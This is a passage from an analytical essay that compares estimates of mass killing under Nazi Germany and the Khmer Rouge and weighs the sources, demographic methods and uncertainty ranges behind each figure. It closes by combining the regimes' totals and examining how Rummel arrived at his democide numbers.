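| Ghettos, labour camps and concentration camps | 800,000 to 1 million |
| Other violence, including forced marches | at least 250,000 |

These categories add up to between 5.75 and 5.95 million, so "six million" is rounded. People were using the figure before anyone could have calculated it. As Chan (2025) explains in *Europe by Numbers*, scholars trace it to a remark that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, made in August 1944, before the killing ended. The Soviet writer Ilya Ehrenburg published the same number in *Pravda* that December. Neither statement is good evidence for the toll, but later counts from several kinds of record came close to six million.

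One way to estimate the Jewish death toll is a population balance, which subtracts the number of survivors from the pre-war population. The Nuremberg indictment of 1945 stated that 9.6 million Jews had lived in the parts of Europe under Nazi domination and that 5.7 million of them had disappeared. *The Number of Jews in Europe* (2020), a post on Holocaust Controversies, a blog that rebuts Holocaust denial, derives a pre-war population of about 9.3 million from a 1991 study edited by the historian Wolfgang Benz. With the same number of survivors, this smaller population would lower the toll by about 0.3 million. Survivors are also hard to count. According to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, 1.5 million Jews fled or were evacuated to the Soviet interior after the German invasion, and a careless count could include them among the dead.

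For western Europe, historians can work from deportation lists. Serge Klarsfeld used them to identify about 76,000 Jews deported from France, of whom about 2,500 survived.

The best records for Poland are the SS's own statistics. Only one comprehensive study made for the SS chief, Heinrich Himmler, survived the war, according to *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution*, an older page by the US museum. In that study, the statistician Richard Korherr reported that 1,274,166 Jews had by the end of 1942 passed through the camps of the General Government, the part of occupied Poland that Germany did not annex.

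The same total appears in a radio message that the SS officer Hermann Höfle sent in January 1943. British codebreakers intercepted it, but historians did not notice it in the archives until about 2000. Höfle listed arrivals of 24,733 at Majdanek, 434,508 at Belzec, 101,370 at Sobibor and 71,355 at Treblinka. These figures add up to his total only if the Treblinka figure is 713,555, so someone evidently dropped a digit. The message shows how many people the SS counted at each camp, but it does not independently confirm Korherr's number, since both probably came from the same office.

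Deaths from the mass shootings are harder to count. The Einsatzgruppen, SS and police units that followed the army into the Soviet Union, sent Berlin regular reports of their killings. One report records 33,771 Jews shot in two days at Babi Yar, a ravine near Kyiv. Karl Jäger, who commanded a unit in Lithuania, listed 137,346 killings by December 1941. But other German units and local forces also shot Jews, and Chan notes that the surviving reports are incomplete.

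Soviet investigators often arrived at higher numbers than the Germans. A Soviet booklet of 1942, for example, gave 52,000 dead for Kyiv. The investigators used witnesses, excavations, extrapolation and sometimes guesswork. Western historians have accused them of falsification, but Chan argues that most of their figures were honest estimates of deaths that nobody could count exactly. She faults the Soviet government for refusing to revise the figures after the war.

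Historians' totals differ mainly in their estimates of deaths by shooting. Raul Hilberg, in *The Destruction of the European Jews*, estimated 5.1 million Jewish deaths, including about 1.3 million by shooting. The museum's figure for shootings is 0.7 million higher, but its figure for the killing centres is about the same. Benz's study gives a range of 5.3 to 6.2 million Jewish deaths in total.

### Five million names

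Yad Vashem has worked to identify the victims individually. In November 2025 it announced that it had recovered five million names, according to The Algemeiner's *Names of 5 Million of 6 Million Jews Killed in Holocaust* (2025). About 2.8 million came from Pages of Testimony, forms on which relatives and acquaintances record what they know about a victim. Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Have Identified the Names of Five Million Victims* reports that artificial intelligence may help recover another 250,000.

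The names in the database make a death toll far below five million very hard to defend, but they can't be used to determine whether it was 5.6 or 6 million. In some families and villages, nobody was left to fill in a form. Counting the entries would not give the number of dead either, because since 2014 the database has also included persecuted Jews whose fate is unknown and some who fled to safety.

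Researchers are still collecting evidence about the shootings. Lefkovits (2026) reports in *Yad Vashem inaugurates new center documenting Holocaust killing fields* that the French organisation Yahad-In Unum has identified more than 3,000 killing sites and interviewed over 7,000 witnesses. Many massacres left no Jewish survivors, so most of what is known about them comes from neighbours.

### The rate of killing in Operation Reinhard

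Operation Reinhard was the SS campaign to murder the Jews of the General Government. It lasted from March 1942 to November 1943 and killed about 1.7 million people, most of them at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. The biomathematician Lewi Stone measured the rate of killing in a 2019 paper in *Science Advances*.

The Nazis destroyed nearly all their records of the operation, so Stone used railway data that the historian Yitzhak Arad had published in 1987. According to Live Science's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust*, the data cover 480 deportations from 393 Polish towns and ghettos and include the number of victims and the destination of each. Guards murdered almost everyone within hours of arrival, so Stone could use the deportations to estimate deaths by date. He then added shootings and deaths at Auschwitz.

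The Germans and their helpers killed at least 1.32 million Jews from August to October 1942, or 14,348 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Stone, using a slightly longer period of 100 days, counted 1.47 million, about a quarter of all Jewish victims. Roughly a million died in the three Reinhard camps, 301,000 were shot, and 91,000 died at Auschwitz.

Stone's *Quantifying the Holocaust*, in The Conversation, links the surge to Hitler's July 1942 order to speed up the operation. The killing slowed in November because few Jews remained in the area. Höfle's message, which records almost 1.3 million arrivals by the end of the year, supports the scale of Stone's estimate.

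Stone also challenged the common claim that the Rwandan genocide was faster than the Holocaust. He put the Rwandan rate at 8,000 deaths a day for 100 days, little more than half the peak German rate. The historian Christopher Browning replied that this compares a peak with an average. Six million deaths over the four main years of the Holocaust come to about 4,100 a day, fewer than in Rwanda. Browning also pointed out that historians already knew how concentrated the killing was. He had written in 1992 that at least three-quarters of the victims were still alive in March 1942 and at least three-quarters were dead by February 1943.

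### Soviet prisoners and the Hunger Plan

Soviet prisoners of war were the second-largest group of victims. The museum estimates that about 3.3 million of roughly 5.7 million prisoners died. The German army held many of them in open fields through the winter of 1941–42 with little food or shelter. The historian Christian Gerlach, quoted by Holocaust Controversies (2006), writes that Jews became the largest group of victims only during 1942.

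The prisoners starved partly because Germany had planned to feed its army with Soviet food. *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin* describes the role of Herbert Backe, the food ministry official who drew up what historians call the Hunger Plan. In May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion, officials noted that tens of millions of people would starve if Germany took what it needed. Historians have found no comparable document for Stalin's famine or Mao's.

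Germany never had enough troops to cut off every Soviet city, so the Hunger Plan killed far fewer people than its planners expected. Starvation was deadliest where people could not leave to look for food, as in the prison camps and besieged Leningrad. About a million people died in Leningrad, Richard Evans notes in his review of *Bloodlands* in the London Review of Books. In *Empire of Destruction* (2021), Alex Kay estimates that German hunger policy killed at least two million people in Soviet cities.

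Whether the siege of Leningrad counts as democide depends on which law applies. In 1948 an American military tribunal acquitted Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb over the siege, because the law of war then allowed an army to starve out a defended city. Rummel would count the deaths because he applies the later ban on starving civilians. A stronger reason to count them is that in September 1941 German commanders received an order to reject any offer of surrender, because Germany did not want to feed the inhabitants. If Germany had only wanted to capture the city, it would have accepted a surrender.

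### Poles, Roma and other victims

Kay covers seven groups of victims, including the Jews, and estimates more than 13 million deaths in all. The table compares his figures with the museum's current ones. Some of his figures come from Delport's review of his book (2022).

| Non-Jewish victims | Museum | Kay |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet prisoners of war | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Starved residents of Soviet cities | no figure | at least 2 million |
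| Civilians killed in reprisals and anti-partisan operations | no figure | 1 million |
| Poles | 1.8 million | 285,000 (100,000 of the elite and 185,000 in Warsaw) |
| Disabled people | 250,000–300,000 | 300,000 |
| Roma | 250,000–500,000 | 200,000 |
| Serbs killed by Croatia's Ustaša government | over 310,000 | not included |

Kay's Polish figure covers particular campaigns of mass killing, while the museum's also includes Poles who died in other ways, for instance in camps. The Polish Institute of National Remembrance gives a higher figure of 2.77 million, cited in Holocaust Rescue's *World War II Casualties of Poland*, but that includes all ethnic Poles who died under German occupation, whether or not they were murdered.

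Disabled people were among the regime's first victims. Doctors and nurses first killed disabled German children by starvation and lethal injection. The Nazis later gassed psychiatric patients, before they built the killing centres. The museum also estimates that the regime killed tens of thousands of German political opponents, tens of thousands of concentration camp prisoners it classed as criminals or "asocials", about 1,700 Jehovah's Witnesses, and hundreds or possibly thousands of men accused of homosexuality.

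### Why the totals run from 11 million to 20.9 million

The published totals differ mostly because they treat Soviet and Polish civilians differently.

| Source | Total (millions) | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder | 11–12 | Counts deliberate killing of noncombatants; the higher figure adds foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and camps |
| Museum, current figures (added up here) | about 12 | Gives no figure for non-Jewish Soviet civilians |
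| Kay | 13 | Includes starved Soviet cities and reprisals, but fewer Poles |
| Museum, older figures (added up here) | about 17.4 | Includes 5.7 million non-Jewish Soviet civilians |
| Rummel | 20.9 | Uses a broader definition and higher estimates for Slavs |

The museum's older page listed about 7 million Soviet civilians, 1.3 million of them Jewish. It also warned that historians could not reliably separate people targeted for their race from resistance members, victims of reprisals and civilians killed in the fighting. Most of the drop in the total from 17.4 to 12 million comes from the current page leaving out this row, not from new evidence that fewer of these people died.

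Some of the distinctions would be hard to draw even with better data. When German troops burned a village near a partisan base and shot its inhabitants, they called it a military operation, but according to the older page, nearly all civilian deaths in such operations had a racist component because the troops wilfully disregarded civilian life. That disregard would meet Rummel's standard of recklessness, but a civilian hit by a stray shell would still not be a murder victim.

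Rummel again uses the Geneva Conventions and their later protocols to separate democide from war deaths. He added the lowest estimates for each event and then the highest to get a range of 15 to 31.6 million, and chose 20.9 million as the most likely figure. His estimate for Jews, 5.3 million, is below the museum's, so the excess comes from other groups, especially the 10.5 million Slavs he counts as victims of genocide. Some of his smaller figures are also doubtful. For example, he attributes 220,000 deaths to the persecution of homosexuals, while the museum gives hundreds or possibly thousands.

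### Low, central and high totals

The table below covers 1933–1945. It groups ghetto deaths with camp deaths because ghetto inhabitants were prisoners, and it classes hunger deaths in Soviet cities as famine even though Germany planned them.

| Deaths in millions | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews killed by gas, shooting or other violence | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Soviet prisoners of war shot | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
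| Poles killed directly | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Civilians killed in reprisals and anti-partisan operations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Disabled people, Roma and Serbs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Jews who died in ghettos and camps | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Other deaths of Soviet prisoners of war | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Poles who died in camps, prisons and forced labour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Starvation in Leningrad and other Soviet cities | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
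| **Direct killing** | **6.3** | **8.0** | **10.7** |
| **Direct killing plus camps and deportations** | **11.1** | **12.8** | **15.7** |
| **Direct killing plus camps, deportations and famine** | **12.0** | **15.0** | **18.5** |

The last row is rounded to the nearest half million. The low figures for Jews come from Hilberg, the central figures from the museum, and the high figures from Benz's upper limit. The central total is about 2 million higher than Kay's, mainly because it uses the museum's figure for Poles.

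Several of the other figures are assumptions:

- The central column divides the museum's 1.8 million Poles equally between direct killing and other deaths, since no reliable breakdown exists. The high column divides 2.3 million, which is halfway between the museum's figure and the Polish institute's.
- Estimates of how many Soviet prisoners the Germans shot run from about 140,000 to over 500,000. A higher figure moves deaths from one row to another without changing the total.
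- The high column uses the older figure of 5.7 million non-Jewish Soviet civilians and assigns half of them to killing and half to hunger. It probably includes some civilians who died in the fighting.
- A few hundred thousand people may appear twice, because Kay's million reprisal victims include some Poles.

The table leaves out soldiers who died in battle and, in the low and central columns, civilians caught in the fighting. It also leaves out deaths from German air raids, which killed about 60,000 people in Britain alone. Some of these deaths would count as direct killing, but no Europe-wide count separates deaths in attacks on whole cities from deaths in attacks on military targets. The table also omits deaths from the famine in occupied Greece, because German requisitions and the British blockade both contributed to it.

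### Snyder's comparison of Hitler and Stalin

In The New York Review of Books, the historian Timothy Snyder concludes that the Germans killed more people than the Soviets did. A summary by the blog PhD in History (2011) gives his figures as 11 to 12 million noncombatants for Germany and 6 to 9 million for the Soviet Union under Stalin, depending on the measure. His book *Bloodlands* gives a separate figure of 14 million, which combines both regimes' victims but covers only the lands between Berlin and Moscow. In an exchange of letters between Bennett and Applebaum, Snyder explains that the 14 million also excludes war casualties and people who died as labourers in camps.

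Snyder's conclusion is secure for direct killing, where the central estimates are 8 million deaths for Germany and 1 million for Stalin. It also holds when deaths from camps and deportations are included, which brings the totals to 12.8 million and 4 million. One reason is that, outside the war years, a large majority of Gulag prisoners survived, whereas almost nobody survived Treblinka.

Including all famine deaths narrows the gap between the German and Soviet death tolls. The central estimates are then 15 million for Germany and 12 million for the Soviet Union, and the ranges overlap. Anyone who holds Stalin responsible for all the famine deaths, and accepts a high estimate of them, could therefore reasonably conclude that he killed as many people as Hitler.

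## Democratic Kampuchea

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years and caused about 1.9 million deaths in a country of some 8 million people. This is the smallest toll of the four regimes but the largest as a share of the population. Probably more than half of the victims died by violence, and the rest of hunger, disease and overwork. The total could be several hundred thousand higher or lower, because Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998.

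The regime took power on 17 April 1975, when its army captured Phnom Penh at the end of a five-year civil war. It emptied the cities, sent their inhabitants to work on the land, and abolished money and markets. A Vietnamese invasion drove it out on 7 January 1979.

### Thirty-six years without a census

The 1962 census counted 5.73 million people. To calculate the population in April 1975, demographers have to estimate thirteen years of births, deaths and migration, including five years of war, American bombing and refugee flight. In 1972 Jacques Migozzi projected a 1975 population of 8.5 million, while Judith Banister and Paige Johnson later estimated it at 7.3 million. The difference of 1.2 million is larger than some estimates of the entire death toll.

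*The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia* (Kiernan, 2003) argues for a Cambodian population of about 8 million. The United Nations had estimated 7.89 million in mid-1974, and a Cambodian statistician who worked for the Khmer Rouge learned of a similar figure in 1975. The regime's own population figures fell from 7.74 million in March 1976 to 7.33 million that August.

The evidence for the end of the period is better. Local officials counted 6.59 million people at the end of 1980. Some observers suspected them of inflating the numbers to get more aid, but Heuveline projected the 1998 census backward and got a compatible result, 6.1 to 6.6 million for January 1979.

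### Estimates from population figures and survivors

In 1984, the historian Michael Vickery made the lowest of the well-known estimates, 741,000 excess deaths. He projected the 1962 census forward to 7.64 million people in 1975 and compared this with an official figure of 6.8 million for 1981. His estimate is low because his starting population was low and his final one high. He attributed 300,000 of the deaths to executions, a figure he called a subjective assessment of survivors' accounts.

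Kiernan estimated the toll in two ways. First, he used interviews with about 500 families to estimate the deaths in each ethnic and regional group, which totaled 1.67 million. Second, he started with a population of 7.89 million in 1975, after the regime had expelled 150,000 ethnic Vietnamese, and assumed natural growth of 1% a year. This gave an expected population of 8.21 million in January 1979. Banister and Johnson's estimate for that date was 6.36 million, so about 1.85 million people were missing.

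The second result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. With no natural growth, Kiernan's calculation would give 1.53 million deaths, and with 2% a year it would give 2.18 million. He nevertheless writes that one may "safely conclude" that between 1.67 and 1.87 million people died, a range that spans only a few researchers' best guesses.

The upper end comes from Marek Sliwinski, who collected about 1,260 accounts in France, Thailand and Cambodia, most of them between 1989 and 1991. He estimated 1.84 or 1.87 million deaths, depending on which of two sets of assumptions he used. The Khmer Rouge often killed the relatives of people they suspected, and Sliwinski found that deaths were concentrated in particular families, but he did not correct for families with no survivor left to interview. Surveys like his also share a weakness with the census calculations, since both depend on the 1975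 population to turn a death rate into a number of deaths.

The government that Vietnam installed in 1979 reached a much higher figure, 3.3 million, by adding up reports of deaths from across the country. It did not try to remove duplicates, so a man whose three sisters each reported his death could be counted three times. The number still appears in official commemorations. In January 2026 the state news agency AKP wrote that the regime had killed "more than three million" people, according to Việt Nam News' *January 7 Victory* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Chiến thắng 7/1* (2026), which appears to report the same article, gives "nearly 3 million".

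The Khmer Rouge tribunal, formally the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), commissioned a report from the demographers Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam. They estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths, 800,000 to 1.3 million of them violent, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *KRT releases demographic survey results*. Because they relied partly on earlier academic and government surveys, their agreement with Kiernan and Sliwinski is weaker confirmation than agreement from a new survey would be.

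### Heuveline's 10,000 simulations

In an earlier study, *Between one and three million* (1998), Heuveline estimated 1.5 to 2 million excess deaths under the regime. He used the electoral lists that the United Nations compiled in 1992, which gave people's ages year by year but covered only adults. For his 2015 study, he replaced the lists with the 1998 census and calculated the toll 10,000 times, drawing random values for the unknowns each time.

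The model divides the population by sex and five-year age group. It projects the 1962 population forward to the day the Khmer Rouge took power and the 1998 population backward to the day they fell. After allowing for births, migration and normal deaths under the regime, the difference between the two is the number of excess deaths.

Heuveline varied 47 inputs. Eighteen concern the years before the regime, 24 the years after it, and five the regime itself. They include:

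- the share of people whom each census missed, which he put at about 3.2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point;
- excess deaths in the civil war, anywhere from 50,000 to 250,000;
- emigrants between 1975 and 1978, anywhere from 100,000 to 300,000;
- deaths in the famine that followed the regime's fall, about 150,000, with a standard deviation of 50,000.

The computer produced 100 versions of the 1975 population and 100 versions of the 1979 population. It paired every 1975 version with every 1979 version, and drew new values for the five remaining inputs for each pair.

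The median result was 1.90 million excess deaths, and 95% of the results lay between 1.20 and 2.76 million. About one simulation in 200 gave fewer than a million deaths, and a similar share gave more than three million, so both Vickery's figure and the official one are very unlikely. The familiar range of "one to two million" contained 60% of the results, while the narrower range of 1.5 to 2.25 million contained 69%. Heuveline also estimated a birth deficit of 358,000.

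The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows exactly how many people lived in Cambodia in 1975. Heuveline's 95% interval for that population runs from 7.62 to 8.75 million, about twice the width of his interval for January 1979. Most of this uncertainty built up during the civil war, when deaths, births and departures became harder to estimate. He found that no single input dominated the result, so better evidence on any one input would narrow the interval only slightly.

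Heuveline made the distributions wide to avoid overstating how much demographers agree, and he treated the inputs as independent. He thinks any real correlations would probably reduce the uncertainty, but only a little over periods this short.

### Killing, hunger and the mass graves

Heuveline estimates that 1.09 million of the deaths were violent, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 1.46 million. To split the deaths by age, he set natural mortality at the highest plausible level and classed the remaining deaths as violent. At that level, natural mortality accounted for every excess death in one age group of women. This method probably underestimates violent deaths, at least for women.

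Men made up more than 80% of the violent deaths in the median estimate. At the death rates of those years, life expectancy at birth was about 8 years for boys and about 17 for girls.

Survivors' accounts suggest a somewhat smaller share of killings. Sliwinski's respondents attributed 36% of the excess deaths to violence, but in another 13% of cases the person had disappeared or the cause was unknown. Heuveline reassigns some of these and gets 720,000 to 840,000 violent deaths, around the lower end of his own interval. Some early estimates were far lower. In 1981, Ea Meng-Try considered any figure above 120,000 totally unrealistic, but the lowest result in Heuveline's simulations was 377,000.

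By 2004 the Documentation Center of Cambodia, a research institute that grew out of a Yale University project, had mapped 20,442 grave pits and estimated that they held 1,112,829 bodies. This estimate is very close to Heuveline's number of violent deaths, but Kiernan gives good reasons not to treat it as confirmation. Nobody has exhumed all the pits, counted the bodies or established how each person died. Some graves also held victims of hunger and disease, as the survivor Pin Yathay reported from Pursat province.

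The figures do not match even at Choeung Ek, the best-known execution site. The regime reportedly killed at least 12,499 prisoners who had passed through S-21, its main security prison, but by 2009 investigators had recovered the remains of only 8,895 people at the site.

Craig Etcheson, a researcher on the Khmer Rouge, used the centre's figures to defend the official toll. He assumed that everyone in the graves had been executed and that executions caused as little as a third of all deaths, which gives a total of about 3.3 million. If executions caused half of all deaths, the total would be only 2.2 million.

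Violent deaths also include some that were not direct killings by the regime. Soldiers and others died in the border war with Vietnam, and some people died in accidents such as mine explosions. No estimate shows how many such deaths there were.

The non-violent deaths, about 800,000, are easier to classify as democide than most of the deaths in Mao's famine, because Khmer Rouge officials controlled food, work and movement in every village and could see the effects. Some treated complaints about hunger as a political threat. The ECCC's *Treatment of the Cham*, an extract from the tribunal's indictment, cites a weekly report from the north-west about Cham evacuees who had protested about their food. The report's writer promised to find the head of their movement "in order to sweep clean". The report reached zone officials, so it is evidence of what they knew, though not necessarily of what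 Pol Pot knew.

### Chams, Vietnamese and people from the cities

The Chams, a Muslim minority, died at about twice the rate of the Khmer majority. Kiernan estimates that 90,000 of 250,000 Chams died, or 36%, compared with 18.7% of ethnic Khmers. Other estimates of Cham deaths range from Vickery's 11,000 to more than 500,000 by the Cham researcher Ysa Osman. The two differ largely because they disagree about the size of the Cham population, which Osman assumes was 700,000, or 10% of the country.

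Kiernan's population figure has better support. Counts in 1874, 1936 and 1955 put the Chams at around 3% of the population, and 3% of 8 million is about 240,000. A count in 1982 found 182,256 Chams, which implies about 163,000 in Cambodia in early 1979. Another 11,700 had fled abroad. The indictment gives the same death rates as Kiernan and credits them to Tabeau and Kheam, who probably took them from him.

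For much of the period, the regime suppressed Cham religion, language and dress and dispersed Cham villages. The persecution worsened after two villages rebelled in late 1975. The chairman of Koh Phal, one of the two, estimated that 183 of its 1,864 inhabitants survived the regime. Witnesses also described waves of killing in 1977 and 1978. A woman arrested in July 1978 recalled that a cadre at Trea village ordered captives to separate into Chams, Khmers and people of mixed race. She survived by saying she was Khmer.

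The regime expelled most of the country's ethnic Vietnamese in 1975. It killed an estimated 20,000 of those who remained, according to The Irish Times' *Khmer Rouge Cambodia court rejects genocide appeal of last surviving leader* (2022), which also repeats the discredited upper figure of 500,000 for the Chams.

Evacuated city dwellers were the largest group at special risk. The Khmer Rouge distrusted them and called them "new people", a label it also gave to others who had come under its control only at the end of the war. In his 1996 book *The Pol Pot Regime*, Kiernan estimated that 25% of the Khmers among the new people died, compared with 15% of the rural Khmers who were already living under Khmer Rouge rule. By his figures, new people made up about two-fifths of the population and just over half of the dead. A 2000 health survey that asked Cambodians about their siblings also found higher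 mortality among people from urban or educated backgrounds.

### What the tribunal called genocide

In November 2018 the tribunal convicted two former leaders, Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan, of genocide against the Vietnamese. It convicted only Nuon Chea of genocide against the Chams (*Trial Chamber Case 002/02 Against Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan*, 2020). Nuon Chea died in 2019, before judges could hear his appeal. The appeal judges upheld Khieu Samphan's genocide conviction and life sentence in September 2022 (Ciorciari, *Introductory Note to Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan*).

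These verdicts cover a small part of the death toll. Even on Kiernan's figures, Chams and Vietnamese together made up about 110,000 of the dead. Most victims were Khmers killed by other Khmers for political or social reasons, and *Did the Khmer Rouge commit genocide?* (2015) explains that such killings fall outside the legal definition of genocide. The tribunal treated many of them as crimes against humanity.

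### Low, central and high totals

The table uses Heuveline's medians and 95% intervals for direct killing and for all excess deaths. The shares and annual rates are based on the central estimates.

| Deaths in millions | Low | Central | High | Share of population | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct killing** | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 12% | 4.0% |
| **Direct killing plus camps and deportations** | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 13% | 4.4% |
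| **Direct killing plus camps, deportations and famine** | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 21% | 7.0% |

The share is based on everyone who lived under the regime, about 9 million people, because some victims were children born after April 1975. The annual rate is the number of deaths divided by the average population, 7.2 million, and by the 3.73 years the regime lasted.

The middle row is the least reliable. No published estimate isolates deaths from hunger and disease in prisons or on the marches out of the cities, so the table uses assumed figures of 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000. It lists evacuees who later starved in villages as famine deaths, whereas the Soviet table lists deported peasants under deportations. Treating the evacuees the same way would raise the row's central figure from 1.2 million to about 1.6 million without changing the total.

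## Adding the regimes into one total

The central estimates for the four regimes add up to about 64 million deaths. More than half of these deaths were from famine. About 27 million people were killed directly or died in camps or during deportations, and direct killing accounts for about 16 million of these deaths. Even the highest estimates for all four regimes add up to less than 100 million.

| Deaths in millions, four regimes together | Low ends added | Central | High ends added |
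|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct killing** | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| **Direct killing plus camps and deportations** | 20 | 27 | 35 |
| **Direct killing plus camps, deportations and famine** | 45 | 64 | 88 |

China accounts for 35 million of the 64 million deaths in the central total, and for 30 million of the 43 million difference between the lowest and highest totals. Replacing China's central figure alone with Rummel's 72.4 million for 1949–1975 would raise the total for the four regimes to 101 million.

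### Why the low ends should not be added together

The total of 45 million assumes that the lowest estimate is right for all four countries. If each country had a one in ten chance of a toll that low, and the errors were independent, the chance of all four being that low would be one in 10,000. Some errors would normally offset others, so the range for the total should be narrower than the four countries' ranges added together.

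A common way to combine independent errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. In the broadest count, the low estimates for the Soviet Union, China, Germany and Cambodia are 2.5, 13, 3 and 0.7 million below the central estimates, and these differences combine to 13.6 million. The differences for the high estimates combine to 17.6 million, so the total ranges from about 50 to 82 million. The same method gives about 22 to 32 million without famine and 13 to 19 million for direct killing.

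These ranges are approximate, because only Cambodia's comes from a probability distribution. Errors can also be related, which makes the combined range wider. For example, a historian who assumes too low a normal death rate in both China and the Soviet Union will overstate the deaths from both famines. But a toll of 100 million would be 36 million above the central estimate, about twice as far above it as the top of the range is.

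### Where the same death can enter twice

Deaths on Soviet territory during the war are the easiest to count twice. Soviet prisoners who starved in German camps and civilians who starved in Leningrad belong to the German total, but they also appear in general estimates of Soviet population losses. Snyder's figure of 14 million for the lands between Berlin and Moscow combines victims of the German and Soviet regimes, so adding it to either regime's total would count some deaths twice.

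Longer lists create other overlaps. The German total includes over 310,000 Serbs whom Croatia's Ustaša government killed, so adding a separate entry for wartime Croatia would count them twice. The Chinese total includes some land reform killings from before October 1949, which may also appear in an estimate for the civil war.

A country's total is also easy to confuse with its ruler's. Rummel's 61.9 million covers the Soviet Union until 1987. In *Lethal Politics* (1990), 49.6 million of these deaths fall in the periods from 1929 to 1953, and the other 12.4 million fall before or after.

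### How Rummel chose his numbers

Rummel collected over 8,100 estimates from more than a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes and groups, according to *20th Century Democide*. He divided each regime's killings into small parts, such as a single campaign or a year of camp deaths, and looked for estimates of each part, including extreme ones. He set a low, a middle and a high value for each part, then added up the low, middle and high values separately.

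He had rules for incomplete or vague sources. He treated "at least" as marking a low estimate and "about" as marking a middle one, and he counted "several thousand" as a low of 2,000. He could fill in a missing low estimate by halving the high one, or a missing high estimate by doubling the low one.

When two sets of estimates disagreed, Rummel usually took the lowest low, the highest high and the average of the middle values. In his own example, one set has low, middle and high estimates of 1, 2 and 4.6 million for a year's deaths in communist labour camps, and another has 0.85, 2.5 and 3.5 million. The result is 0.85, 2.25 and 4.6 million.

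Rummel understood that adding up the low estimates gives a total that is too low, and adding up the high estimates gives one that is too high. He wanted a range that was very likely to contain the true number. For his middle values, he relied on exaggerations and underestimates cancelling out.

There is reason to expect that errors in the estimates won't cancel out when the regimes are added together, because an estimate cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. If a government killed 100,000 people, one estimate might be 10,000 and another 1 million. Each is wrong by a factor of ten, but the average of all three figures is 370,000. Choosing a middle value below the average can reduce this bias, as Rummel sometimes did, but that choice is a matter of judgement.

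He published his sources and calculations in detail, which is why other scholars could find the weaknesses.

### From 169 million to 262 million

Rummel (1994) estimated in *Death by Government* that governments murdered 169,198,000 people from 1900 to 1987. He attributed 128,168,000 of these deaths to the four governments with the largest tolls: the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China. The book's first chapter gives almost the same number, near 128 million, for Nazi Germany and the communist regimes of the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Vietnam and Yugoslavia. This second figure would support Clare's claim about totalitarian regimes if the estimates behind it were sound.

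Rummel first put the total for 1900 to 1999 at 174 million. He later added 38 million for Mao's famine and 50 million for colonial rule, and these two revisions make up a third of his final total of 262 million.

Rummel's original figure for colonial deaths was 870,000. He raised it after realising how many deaths he had missed in the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. He had recorded only 25,000 there, while other writers' estimates ran from 3 million to more than 20 million. He reasoned that forced labour had also killed people in other colonies, and estimated "something like 50 million" deaths for Africa and Asia from 1900 to independence. This figure is a guess covering several empires, not a sum of separate estimates.

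The evidence from the Congo is hard to fit into a twentieth-century total. Cox, in *Author Hochschild Recounts Lost History of Horror in the Belgian Congo*, reports Adam Hochschild's figure of some 10 million deaths under Leopold's rule from 1884 to 1907, but most of those years were before 1900. Some of the other figures Rummel consulted measure population decline, so they may include births that never happened as well as deaths.

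Rummel's estimates for the four rulers totaled more than 100 million deaths before he counted any from Mao's famine. *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) reproduces his 1994 list. The table compares that list with the central estimates, which also exclude the famine.

| Deaths in millions, excluding Mao's famine | Rummel's 1994 list | Central estimates |
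|---|---|---|
| Stalin | 42 | 12.0 |
| Mao | 38 | 8.7 |
| Hitler | 21 | 15.0 |
| Pol Pot | 2 | 1.9 |
| **Total** | **103** | **38** |

Rummel's figure for Mao includes about 3.4 million deaths before 1949, but these explain little of the gap. Most of the gap comes from the Soviet Union and China, for which he relied heavily on assumed camp populations and death rates.

### Dulić's test on Yugoslavia

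Dulić examined Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito, who led the communist Partisans during the Second World War and governed the country afterwards. He traced the estimates to their sources and concluded that they were largely hearsay and unscholarly claims, often by highly biased authors. One of these authors was Ivo Omrčanin, a former foreign ministry official of the Ustaša state.

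Rummel's *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide* shows how one unexplained figure could affect a death toll estimate. Omrčanin wrote that the Chetniks, Serb royalist guerrillas, had killed 500,000 Croats. Rummel noted that Omrčanin did not explain the number and that no other source came close to it, but he still used it as his high value and set the middle value at a fifth of it, or 100,000.

For Tito's regime, Rummel estimated 585,000 to 2.13 million deaths, with a middle value of over a million. He set aside three published estimates of the regime's toll, all below his own low figure, because two covered only part of the killing and the third had no stated basis. Many of his categories overlapped, since a murdered Croat might be counted again as a murdered "collaborator". To correct for this, he assumed that 75% of the Croats in the low estimate were duplicates, 50% in the middle one and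 25% in the high one.

Demographic evidence shows roughly how large the error is. In the 1980s the demographers Bogoljub Kočović and Vladimir Žerjavić separately estimated that about a million people had died from all causes in Yugoslavia during the war. Rummel's low estimate for wartime democide by all sides was 1.23 million, excluding deaths in battle.

He had compared his figures with the official toll of 1.7 million war dead and found that his middle and high totals were much larger. Even the official toll was too high. It matched a calculation that a statistical official had made in two weeks in 1947, which measured the total population loss, including missing births.

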